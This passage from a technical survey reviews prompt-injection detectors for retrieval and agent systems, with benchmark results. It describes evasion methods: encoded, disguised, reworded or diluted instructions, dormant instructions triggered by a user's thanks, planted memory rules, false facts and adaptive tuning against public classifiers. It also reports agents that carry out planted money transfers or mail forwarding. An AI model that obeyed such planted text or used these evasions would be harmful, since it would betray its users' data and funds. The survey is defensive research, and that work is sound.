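Developers can also include disguised attacks in the training data, so that the fragments are no longer unfamiliar. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested classifiers trained this way. Their main collection has 35,000 English prompts, slightly more than half of them attacks. They used 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. They kept all paraphrased and disguised versions of a prompt in the same set, so no test attack was a variant of a training attack.

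Additional test sets covered disguised attacks, harmless text about security, and prompts from specialised fields or in unfamiliar formats. Shire and Kim trained three classifiers of their own: one based on word counts and two fine-tuned models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each classifier five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They also tested four published detectors. Except for the two that return only a verdict, all the detectors in the table have a threshold of 0.5:

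| Detector | Disguised attacks detected | Harmless security-related text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained for the benchmark | 98.7% | 38.3% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the benchmark | 98.8% | 47.0% |
| Word counts, trained for the benchmark | 96.5% | 40.9% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 97.0% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 32.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 48.4% | 18.0% |

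The 405 disguised attacks contained look-alike characters, zero-width characters, or digits in place of letters in key words. The three classifiers trained for the benchmark caught nearly all of them. Even the word-count classifier did, although it cannot decode disguised words. It probably succeeded because much of each attack remained readable and the training data contained the same kinds of disguise. Shire and Kim therefore claim only that the test measures sensitivity to known disguises, not resistance to new ones.

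Disguise also explains little of Prompt Guard 2's poor result. It caught 36.9% of the attacks in the main test set, most of which had no such disguise, so its low score mainly reflects its narrow definition of an attack. Protect AI's classifier caught a slightly larger share of the disguised attacks than of those in the main test set. The two sets contain different mixtures of attacks, so small differences in detection rates are weak evidence of how disguise affects detection.

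Training on disguised examples does not slow down each check. But developers have to retrain the classifier whenever they learn of a new disguise, and an attacker who can repeatedly test text against it may find one first.

### Encoded and encrypted text

Encoding rewrites a whole instruction in another notation, commonly Base64, which represents any data with 64 printable characters. The classifier receives a long string with no words in it, and the tokens are short runs of letters and digits like those in serial numbers or embedded images. Unless the training data included encoded attacks, nothing in the string raises the score, but a capable language model may still be able to decode it.

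The countermeasure is a program that searches each passage for strings in common encodings, decodes them and sends any readable result to the classifier. This takes little computing time for prose, where such strings are rare. It takes more for technical documents and code, which contain many encoded strings, such as certificates, keys and images, most of which decode to nothing readable. An attacker can also apply one encoding on top of another, so the program has to repeat the process. It needs a limit on the number of rounds and the size of the output, or a hostile file could use up the system's computing time.

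A program cannot decode encrypted text without the key and the decryption method. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that encrypted instructions could make xAI's assistant leak users' personal data.

An operator can instead flag text for being unreadable, whatever it may say. One measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. If 64 characters are equally common, the entropy is log₂ 64, or 6 bits per character. English prose has a little over 4. Encrypted data in Base64 comes close to 6 if the string is long enough. But a string of n characters cannot have an entropy above log₂ n, so a 20-character string has at most 4.3 bits and may be indistinguishable from prose by this measure.

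The number of false alarms from flagging long unreadable strings depends on the store. Such strings should be rare on a wiki about travel expenses, so an operator can quarantine them there without many false alarms. In a code repository, the same rule would flag ordinary keys and test data. Checking words against a dictionary would catch shorter strings, but it would also flag every page in a language the dictionary does not cover.

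### Rewording and translation

An attacker can disguise an instruction by rewording it, without using strange characters. The classifier then receives fluent prose that lacks the stock phrases that would raise its score. Normalising and decoding do not help because the text contains nothing to clean or decode.

Shire and Kim tested a mild form of rewording by having GPT-4o-mini write 250 attacks in the vocabulary of each of four fields. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of the attacks in medical, legal and financial vocabulary, but only 43.5% of those in programming vocabulary. The word-count classifier caught 91.6% of the programming attacks, so they were not inherently hard to detect. DistilBERT had apparently learned cues that those attacks lacked. GPT-4o-mini had also paraphrased some of the training attacks, so attacks by other writers could be harder for all the classifiers to detect.

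The obvious countermeasure is to train the classifier on varied examples, but nobody can collect every possible wording. PromptSleuth addresses the problem more directly by comparing tasks, though this makes checks slower.

Translating an attack into another language can also get it past a classifier trained mostly on English. The classifier's training data may contain no attacks in that language, even if the language model understands it well. An operator can use a multilingual classifier or translate each passage into English before scoring it. Translation adds a model call for every passage, and translation errors can make the score wrong. Flagging all text in unexpected languages takes less computation, but is impractical for an organisation whose staff write in several languages.

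### Dilution in long documents

Dilution leaves the instruction itself unchanged and surrounds it with harmless text. Many classifiers compute their score from a single summary vector for the whole window. Each token contributes to that vector according to its attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a simplified classifier with one layer of attention, suppose the attack takes up m of the n tokens and each attack token gets w times the weight of a harmless one. The attack's share of the total weight is

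mw / (mw + n − m)

If each attack token has 10 times the weight of any other token (w = 10), 20 attack tokens have 71% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens but only 17% in a text of 1,000. The attack's share may fall less steeply in a real classifier, which has many layers and can learn to concentrate on a suspicious sentence.

Cloudflare (2026), which hosts code for its customers, asked seven language models to screen 100 whole scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive. The models detected nearly 100% of scripts under 500 KB, but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB. At roughly four characters per token, 3 MB is about 750,000 tokens, which is more than many models can process at once. Cloudflare attributes the decline partly to this limit and partly to dilution of the harmful code in files that did fit.

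The researchers also inserted comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. When these comments made up less than 1% of a file, average detection fell from 67% to 53%. When they made up more than 25%, detection rose to 99%, because the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud.

These figures do not apply directly to RAG. The models had to decide whether a program was malicious, not whether a text contained an instruction aimed at another model. The large scripts were large because they included public software libraries, and they may have differed from the small ones in other ways. A 512-token passage is only about 2 KB, so the result is most relevant to a judge that reads whole documents before storage.

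Scoring overlapping windows separately limits how much harmless text can surround an instruction, at the cost of more classifier calls and more false alarms.

Extra text can also raise a classifier's score. Shire and Kim padded harmless security-related prompts to imitate text buried in a retrieved passage, and their DeBERTa classifier flagged 79.6% of the padded prompts. It had flagged 38.3% of the full set the prompts came from.

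### False alarms on harmless text about security

In *PIDS-Bench*, the classifiers that were good at catching disguised attacks also flagged a lot of harmless text about security. The test set has 1,472 harmless prompts. Shire and Kim selected 872 of them by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible. Two annotators judged whether 200 prompts were harmless and agreed on 199.

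DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test set, but 31.4% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections and 48.1% of those written for the test. Vocabulary explains part of the difference. A simple list of suspicious phrases and patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test set but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security-related prompts. Sentence structure also matters. Among the prompts from public collections, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of those with an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the rest.

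Raising the threshold did not solve the problem because most false alarms had high scores. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 62.8% of the harmless security-related prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more, with few in between. A threshold high enough to let the high-scoring prompts through would also let through many attacks.

Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range in small steps, looking for one that gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the main test set and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on the prompts from public collections. None of their three classifiers met both conditions in any training run. Among thresholds that met the F1 condition, the lowest false-alarm rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-count classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

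Recalibrating the scores did not help either. Temperature scaling with a constant of about 2 roughly halved DeBERTa's calibration error, but the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 stayed the same. Scaling divides the gap between the two logits by a positive constant, which cannot change the gap's sign, so every score stays on the same side of 0.5. For example, a harmless prompt with a score of 0.9 has a gap of about 2.2. Dividing by 2 reduces the gap to 1.1 and the score to 0.75, so the classifier still flags the prompt.

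Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. The added examples resembled the prompts written for the test, so the classifiers seem to have learned that style of harmless text rather than how to recognise harmless discussion of security in general. This strengthens the doubt about PIGuard's improvement on NotInject, where the added training sentences and the test sentences also had a common origin.

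The test deliberately concentrates on difficult text, so these percentages do not predict false-alarm rates for a whole document store. They are more relevant to a store of security manuals, incident reports or guidance on writing prompts. Training on harmless examples from that store might reduce the false alarms where the written examples did not, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

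## Dormant instructions, ordinary-looking requests and false facts

An attacker doesn't need obfuscation if the plain wording of an attack differs from the malicious examples the classifier was trained on. Most classifiers were trained on commands that take effect immediately and openly contradict the model's earlier instructions. A stored passage can instead contain an instruction to act later, a request the user could plausibly have made, or a false statement with no instruction.

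### Instructions that wait for a condition

A dormant instruction takes effect only when a later condition is met. Suppose an attacker plants a passage instructing an assistant to forward the user's mail after the user thanks it. The assistant retrieves the passage while answering a question about train fares, and answers correctly. But the passage remains in the conversation, and the assistant may forward the mail when the user thanks it. The attacker could also tie the instruction to a particular person, task or date, so that it does nothing during testing.

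In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a delayed instruction of this kind in Google's Gemini. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues measured how much the delay helps an attacker. They built 896 matched pairs of attacks in AgentDojo's simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments. Both attacks in a pair had the same goal and sat in the same document, but one gave the instruction outright and the other made it conditional.

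Each run had two turns. The assistant first carried out a harmless task that brought the document into its prompt and then received a harmless message containing the trigger. An attack succeeded only if the assistant made the tool call the attacker wanted, such as a money transfer, and the environment executed it.

| Model | Immediate instruction | Dormant instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
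| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 2.4% | 16.5% |

The immediate instructions also had a second turn but never took effect in it, so the extra turn does not explain the difference. Triggers that end a conversation, such as thanks or a goodbye, worked best. Grok-4.20 carried out 59.6% of the attacks that used them. Users are probably paying the least attention at that point. Conditions based on a person's identity or a date have not been tested.

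The table only partly supports Szczepaniak and colleagues' conclusion that the models best protected against immediate instructions are the most exposed to dormant ones. Both Qwen models refused every immediate instruction but also refused nearly all the dormant ones. The small Llama model often acted as soon as it read the text, and fewer than half of the attacks counted in its 18.6% had waited for the trigger. A low success rate for immediate instructions is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat dormant ones.

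The researchers also planted dormant and immediate instructions in a file that assistants in nine commercial products had to read, with 30 trials of each kind per product. Dormant instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, and immediate ones in at most 3%. With so few trials, the lowest result for dormant instructions is compatible with a true rate of 27% to 61%. Several of the products ran small, fast models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

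Training the language model to resist injection did not fully protect it against dormant instructions. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to follow the user's instructions over planted ones, followed none of the immediate instructions but 11.8% of the dormant ones, in each case when the trigger arrived. By then the planted text was part of the conversation's history, which the model treats as more trustworthy than newly retrieved data.

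### What existing classifiers catch

Prompt Guard 2 checks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, but a dormant instruction may not interfere with the user's current request. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and PIShield on 1,870 short documents with dormant instructions and 3,998 harmless ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the attacks, PIGuard 40.5% and PIShield 13.4%.

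At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 2 caught only 16.5% of the attacks. It usually scored attacks higher than harmless documents (AUC 0.95), but most attacks still scored below 0.5. An operator could have tripled detection without retraining by measuring scores on harmless text and lowering the threshold accordingly.

To estimate the effect on attack success, the researchers ran an undefended assistant based on Llama-3.3-70B on 2,002 pairs of attacks and applied each detector to the recorded tool outputs. They counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged any output in that run. This measures which attacks would have failed, but not how many harmless tasks the detector would have interrupted. They then retrained the detectors on dormant instructions and repeated the test. The table also includes DeFuse, their own detector, which has no version without such training:

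| Detector | Detection in documents, as released | Attack success, as released | Detection in documents, retrained | Attack success, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.3% | – | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 22.7% | 87.8% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 31.7% | 89.5% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 9.7% | 99.2% | 29.2% |
| DeFuse | – | – | 99.6% | 25.8% |

As released, PIShield was the worst detector on documents but the best on tool outputs, where it flagged 56.6% of the malicious ones, compared with 17.6% for Prompt Guard 2 and 1.2% for PIGuard. A likely reason is that PIShield detects whether a text contains any instruction. The documents resembled instructions and chat, so harmless ones could also score high, whereas the tool outputs were mostly data records, in which an instruction stands out. Elsewhere the paper gives 18.8% as the best rate on tool outputs for any of the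 three detectors, which contradicts the 56.6% it reports for PIShield.

PIShield's poor result after retraining is probably an artefact of the researchers training it on texts cut off at 256 tokens and then applying it to texts of up to 4,096.

### Retraining and DeFuse

Retraining Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard removed more than three-quarters of the successful attacks, so a lack of training examples caused much of their original weakness. But immediate instructions still succeeded 12.9% of the time against Prompt Guard 2 and 8.0% against PIGuard, while SecAlign blocked them all. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore recommend using a trained detector together with a hardened model.

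DeFuse is much simpler than the other detectors. It moves a 15-word window across the text, five words at a time, and converts each window into 384 numbers with FastText, an older method of representing words. A linear classifier scores each window, and the text receives the highest score. The short window keeps surrounding text from diluting an attack, and an attack's position within a document made almost no difference to detection. A check took 1.16 milliseconds, compared with 31 for Prompt Guard 2 and 139 for PIShield. The researchers intend DeFuse to supplement a general injection classifier, not replace it.

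DeFuse reduced attack success to 3.0% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The 7.5% for Prompt Guard 2 is not directly comparable, because its threshold targeted a 1% false-alarm rate. No threshold gave DeFuse a rate close to 1%, because it scored 4.5% of the harmless tool outputs at 0.9999 or more. At the nearest stricter threshold, its false-alarm rate was 0.10% and 25.8% of attacks succeeded.

The 5% false-alarm setting would be hard to accept in many RAG systems. With five passages per question and independent false alarms, about 23% of questions would lose at least one harmless passage.

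DeFuse is also sensitive to the length of the text because it takes the highest score from many windows. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 6.4% of harmless 20-word texts, 30.6% of 100-word texts and every 2,000-word text. It still ranked attacks above harmless texts very well at 2,000 words, with an AUC of 0.998, so the fault lies in using one threshold for every length. To keep the false-alarm rate for a text of N windows at α, the rate per window should be

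α_window = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

again assuming independent errors. For α = 5%, this is 0.23% for a 100-word text with 22 windows and 0.013% for a 2,000-word text with 402. A RAG system can avoid most of this difficulty by scoring passages of a fixed size with a threshold chosen for that size.

Another doubt is whether DeFuse's training data was varied enough. It consisted of 7,844 texts, half of them Enron emails and half synthetic attacks. A program generated the attacks by combining 32 sentence templates with 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 malicious goals, so the 798,720 possible combinations are variations on a small stock of parts. When the researchers held back 30% of each kind of part for testing, DeFuse caught 88.0% of the unfamiliar attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. But attackers don't have to use the templates, and Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test attacks in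 which the condition had been reworded to avoid detection.

Setting DeFuse's threshold on emails is a smaller problem than the length of the texts it checks. With a threshold set on Enron emails for 5% false alarms, DeFuse flagged between 5.5% and 8.5% of harmless 100-word extracts from other emails, Wikipedia, web pages and government reports. On full-length texts, the rate rose to 46.0% for Wikipedia and 83.9% for government reports, mainly because longer texts contain more windows.

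None of these collections consists mainly of procedures, which would be a harder test because they can combine a condition with an action, as a dormant instruction does. For example, a company's expenses page may require employees to send the receipt to the finance office if a claim exceeds a certain amount. Before adopting DeFuse, an operator should measure how often it flags such pages.

Giving a classifier the user's question could help in principle, since an instruction to forward mail is unrelated to a question about train fares, whether it takes effect now or later. A defence such as IntentGuard, which inspects the instructions a model is about to follow, would have less to detect when the passage is retrieved, so it would have to check again at every later turn and still treat the old passage as untrusted.

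### Instructions saved in memory

The AgentDojo runs lasted only two turns, and a long conversation might push a dormant instruction out of the model's context. An assistant that saves notes can preserve the instruction for much longer. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,896 cases in a simulated environment. An agent encountered the planted text while handling one request, and a later request could trigger it. In between, the text could persist in the conversation, the agent's memory or its "skills", which are saved procedures that the agent reuses.

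The average attack success rates for seven models were:

| What the attacker planted | Attack within one request | Kept in conversation | Kept in memory | Kept in skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that first requires details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

False information was the most effective attack. Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 45.6% for it, but that includes attacks within one request. The average across the three forms of storage alone is 56%.

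They tested guards on four of the models, with 450 cases for each. Without a defence, 31.8% of attacks succeeded. Llama Guard, which screened the text returned by tools and marked unsafe content as untrusted, reduced the rate to 19.8%. AgentDoG, another guard model, screened both the tool returns and every proposed change to memory or skills, and reduced the rate to 16.4%. Adding only cautionary rules to the agent's prompt reduced the rate to 21.4%, almost as low as with Llama Guard.

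This is weak evidence for screening memory writes in particular, because the two guards differ in their models as well as in what they check. Llama Guard is mainly meant to find harmful content, and a planted note about an account number may contain none. For one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, Llama Guard alone did better, with an attack success rate of 9.8% against 11.3%. A fairer test would run the same guard with and without the checks on writes.

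The results give a reason to inspect memory even after an attack appears to have failed. In some runs, the agent saved the planted text but did not act on it on the next request. Li and colleagues gave these agents another opportunity to act on it in a new session, without planting anything more. For Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the success rate among instructions saved in memory from 41.0% to 85.6%.

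Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, studied two working agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, with language models from DeepSeek and Qwen. They planted rules that could pass for a user's preferences, such as inviting a particular person to every new calendar event. A user may want an assistant to remember such a rule, so the wording of the saved note gives a classifier little evidence of an attack. The system also needs a record of whether the rule came from the user or from a document.

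Their defence was a reminder in the prompt, not a classifier. It told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and to ask again before acting on a saved rule that might disclose information. In the calendar tests, its effect on saving depended on the format of the document:

| Agent and source format | Planted rule saved, no reminder | Planted rule saved, with reminder |
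|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, image | 65.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Code, PDF | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Code, plain text | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| OpenClaw, image | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw, PDF | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw, plain text | 100.0% | 66.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to treat images and PDFs as outside material because reading them requires a separate tool. Plain text enters the prompt directly. The plain-text results are more relevant to a RAG system that converts every document to text before indexing it.

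Once a rule was in memory, the reminder had almost no effect. In later sessions, the attack's success rate stayed at 96.7% for Claude Code and went from 97.8% to 96.7% for OpenClaw. These figures come from the calendar tests alone, where the attack was unusually effective. They suggest that a system should check a note before saving it, while it still knows which document prompted the note. Waiting for the note to fade is unreliable. After five harmless tasks, the calendar attack on Claude Code still worked 93.3% of the time, although an email attack on OpenClaw fell from 36.7% to 10.0%.

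### EchoLeak

One stored attack is known to have passed a major product's injection classifier. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how a single email could evade several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the data at risk included Outlook emails, stored files and Teams chats.

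INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5 (high). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft completed its fix in May. Customers did not have to act, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. A single demonstration is not enough to estimate an evasion rate, but it shows that the problem extends beyond test collections.

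### False facts

PoisonedRAG, a knowledge poisoning attack published in 2024, used a few false passages written so that the system would retrieve them for chosen questions and give the attacker's answers. One passage states the wrong number of episodes for a season of a television series. It reads like an ordinary reference article and contains no instructions for the model.

In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai tested nokast-secureRAG on 300 of these passages, each paired with its question. The classifier flagged two (0.7%), and a keyword filter flagged none. Before its training on injections, the small model behind nokast-secureRAG had flagged 14.3%.

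Rai considers this a limit of scope rather than a failure to generalise, because nokast-secureRAG checks whether an instruction in the passage conflicts with the user's request. The argument is sound for the classifier. Suppose two copies of a wiki page differ only in the hour at which the canteen opens. A classifier that receives only the question and the passage has no basis for determining which hour is correct, and more training cannot supply the missing information. A large model's training data may include the number of episodes in a television season, but it is unlikely to include a company's canteen hours or a supplier's bank account number.

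Training a classifier on PoisonedRAG passages would probably raise its score. But a language model wrote those passages, so the classifier might learn only that model's style. It would then flag accurate pages that employees had drafted with the same model and miss a false figure typed by a person.

Rai's explanation for the fall from 14.3% to 0.7% is that training narrowed the model's general tendency to flag unusual text. The fall is not good evidence that training destroyed a useful ability. The test contained no true passages in the same style, so it does not show that the untrained model could tell true statements from false ones. That model had also missed most of the attacks in Rai's main test, so its warnings were unreliable anyway.

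An operator has more reason to call the result a failure. Rai's training collection includes 500 synthetic records labelled "poisoning", and an operator could easily assume that a classifier trained on poisoned knowledge-base entries also catches entries that contain false facts. nokast-secureRAG detected 99.4% of attacks like those in its training data but only 0.7% of passages containing false facts, so it would catch about half the malicious passages in a store with equal numbers of each.

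False facts can cause harmful actions as well as wrong answers. In one simulated case from Li and colleagues, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used a product number that an attacker had planted earlier, and so targeted the wrong product. The user had requested the action, and the agent chose the right tool, so a defence that checks for unauthorised instructions would have found none. A changed bank account number on a supplier's page could misdirect a payment in the same way.

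D-SCAN, which monitors the model's attention, can respond to a false passage, but a correct passage should also influence the answer, especially if it is the only one on the subject. Showing that a statement is false requires information from outside the passage, such as a second document, an official supplier record or a log of who changed the page. Rai therefore recommends a separate check of factual consistency. If a fact appears on only one page, there may be nothing to compare it with.

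## Attackers who test their text against the classifier

Most published detection rates come from fixed collections of attacks that nobody revised after the classifier caught them. An adaptive attacker observes how a defence responds and revises the attack to get past it. Suppose a classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks in a public collection. An attacker who can run the same classifier will plant only the 50 that pass, and the classifier will detect none of them. The published 95% is therefore an upper bound on the detection rate against anyone who can test text first. It remains a reasonable estimate for people who copy an attack from the web and plant it untested.

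Testing is often easy, because PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's classifiers are available for download. Zou and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per text for small classifiers, and at that speed an attacker could score 300,000 texts in an hour without the operator seeing any of the tests.

### What the attacker can observe

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only a system's final output, those who also see its scores, and those who have the full model. A classifier's final output is a label. If the threshold is 0.5 and rewording an attack lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.60, an attacker who sees only labels sees the same label as before, while one who sees scores knows that the rewording helped. An attacker with the full model can calculate how each part of a text affects the score. An operator can withhold scores from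 outsiders, but this achieves little if the classifier is public.

An attacker who plants text in a store gets less feedback than one who attacks a chatbot directly and sees a reply within seconds. They may wait weeks for a user to ask the right question, and often never see the answer. If nothing happens, they can't tell whether the search left the passage out, the classifier blocked it or the model ignored it, so they learn less than they would from seeing the classifier's label. The operator loses the advantage of this limited feedback if the attacker can also question the assistant, as an employee can, or has a copy of the classifier.

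An attacker who tunes text against one detector may gain little against another. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a test in which text was tuned with full access to a detector that reads a language model's activations. The tuning cut that detector's detection rate from 100% to 48% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the same text lowered the rate of the first version of Protect AI's classifier only from 62.5% to 60.0%. These two detectors work very differently, however, whereas a private, retrained version of a public classifier may share many of the original's weaknesses.

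An attacker who guesses wrong about which detector is in use can make an attack easier to catch. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) took about 210 attacks and added a note assuring an AI judge that the text was safe. The judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%, but Prompt Guard 2's fell from 56% to 4%.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who cannot test in advance can still plant many variants at once. If the classifier catches each variant independently with probability 0.95, it catches all 20 of a set with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one passes is

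1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

To keep that chance down to 5%, the classifier would have to catch each variant with probability 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%.

Real variants are not independent. If they all reword one idea, the classifier tends to catch them all or miss them all, which lowers the chance that any gets through. For example, suppose the classifier catches 99% of the variants of nine attack ideas out of ten, but only 59% of the variants of the tenth. Its average detection rate is 95%. If an attacker picks one idea at random and plants 20 variants of it, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%. If the attacker instead plants 20 identical copies of one variant, the chance is 5%.

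An attacker who deliberately tries 20 different ideas is more likely to find one the classifier handles badly. Learning from each failure also improves the attacker's chances. If every failed attempt reduced the chance of catching the next by one percentage point, the chance that at least one of 20 passes would be about 96%.

The variants also have to be retrieved. If the search returns five passages, 20 variants on the same subject compete with one another for those places. Screening at storage helps the attacker here because flagged variants never enter the search, so they can't displace any that passed.

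However, planting many variants leaves evidence. On average the classifier would flag 19 of the 20, and an operator who then checked the same author's other text would find the last one. This works only if someone reviews the flags, and grouping them by author would make the 19 stand out from the false alarms. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can avoid leaving this evidence by planting only text that has already passed.

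*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest in which participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message the organisers had specified. They knew which defences they faced and received feedback on every submission. Teams that succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against Microsoft's text classifier, 159 times against the activation detector TaskTracker and 506 times against an AI judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and the numbers varied enormously between teams. A program could make 506 attempts quickly if it received the same feedback, but an attacker writing to a stranger's mailbox would rarely receive feedback.

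In the contest's second phase, participants faced improved defences and a blocklist of earlier attacks. When the researchers replayed the attacks that had triggered the assistant's email tool, the updated text classifier caught fewer of those from the second phase (48.7%) than from the first (67.8%). The newest TaskTracker model, which uses a different signal, caught more of those from the second phase (99.8%) than from the first (88.1%).

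### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences on AgentDojo with fixed and adaptive attacks. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most effective attack of each kind. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

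The two figures for Qwen3-4B come from different sets of test cases. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases. Adaptive attacks require far more computing, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, chosen because the undefended model had already followed a planted instruction in each. The success rate would therefore probably be higher on these cases even if the attacks were not adapted to the defences. The best attack's success rate against the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%.

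The average over all attacks gives a clearer comparison, because for the undefended model it hardly changed:

| Defence (Qwen3-4B) | Average attack success, fixed | Average attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard stopped nine-tenths of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but gave no measurable protection against adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 33.8% of runs with PIGuard and 32.1% without it, a difference of four runs out of 240, which is too small to show that PIGuard made matters worse. Meta-SecAlign, which hardens the language model itself, kept more of its effect against adaptive attacks.

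These adaptive attackers were not especially strong. Four of the six methods were limited to between 80 and 260 queries per case. On average, the adaptive methods succeeded less than a third of the time even against the undefended model, in cases where a fixed attack was known to work. A better-equipped attacker would probably do more damage to the other defences too.

### Training an agent to check its own actions

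According to He and colleagues, PIGuard fails because it inspects the passage, whose wording the attacker controls and can keep changing. Their own defence, RETA, therefore trains the agent to reason before every tool call about the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. The agent has to identify any text in the latest tool output meant to redirect it, then check that its next action follows from the user's request alone.

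The training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model tries to hijack an undefended agent. It earns a reward for each success and another for using a strategy unlike its earlier ones. In the second, the agent trains on the successful attacks and earns rewards for refusing the planted task, completing the user's task and reasoning properly about the difference between the two.

The reward for variety addresses the problem of training on too narrow a range of attacks, which also affects developers who retrain classifiers on newly discovered ones. In a pilot experiment, an attacking model rewarded only for success settled on two templates. After training on these attacks as well as fixed ones, the agent resisted familiar attacks better, but one unfamiliar kind succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

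RETA kept the average success rate of adaptive attacks to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The most effective method succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%) on Qwen3-4B. The same method succeeded in half the cases against an agent trained only with fixed attacks. On clean inputs, the RETA agent based on Qwen3-4B completed 60.8% of tasks, compared with 61.9% without a defence. But the extra reasoning raised the average time per task from 3.5 to 9.4 seconds in the simulated Slack environment and from 7.7 to 16.7 seconds in the travel one.

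In some of the remaining failures, the agent described the planted instruction as untrusted and then carried it out. In others, it rejected details the user's task required from a tool output, much as IntentGuard rejects every instruction in a document. He and colleagues did not test attacks that persist in documents or memory across sessions, so the results cover only part of the threat from stored injection. RETA also requires access to the agent's weights, which operators who rent a model from a provider usually lack.

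### DataSentinel's published miss rate

DataSentinel prompts a separate language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel treats this as a sign that the text has redirected the model, and flags the text. Its developers trained the model to be especially sensitive to adaptive attacks and reported a near-zero miss rate in tests, even against attackers who adapted to the defence.

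Nasr and colleagues later tested DataSentinel with a stronger attacker. In some tests, a language model had to judge the sentiment of a text while the attacker tried to make it detect spam. In others, the tasks were swapped. DataSentinel missed every attack, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence. The planted text redefined the assigned task instead of openly replacing it, so nothing obvious in it would make the detection model omit the secret key that DataSentinel checks for.

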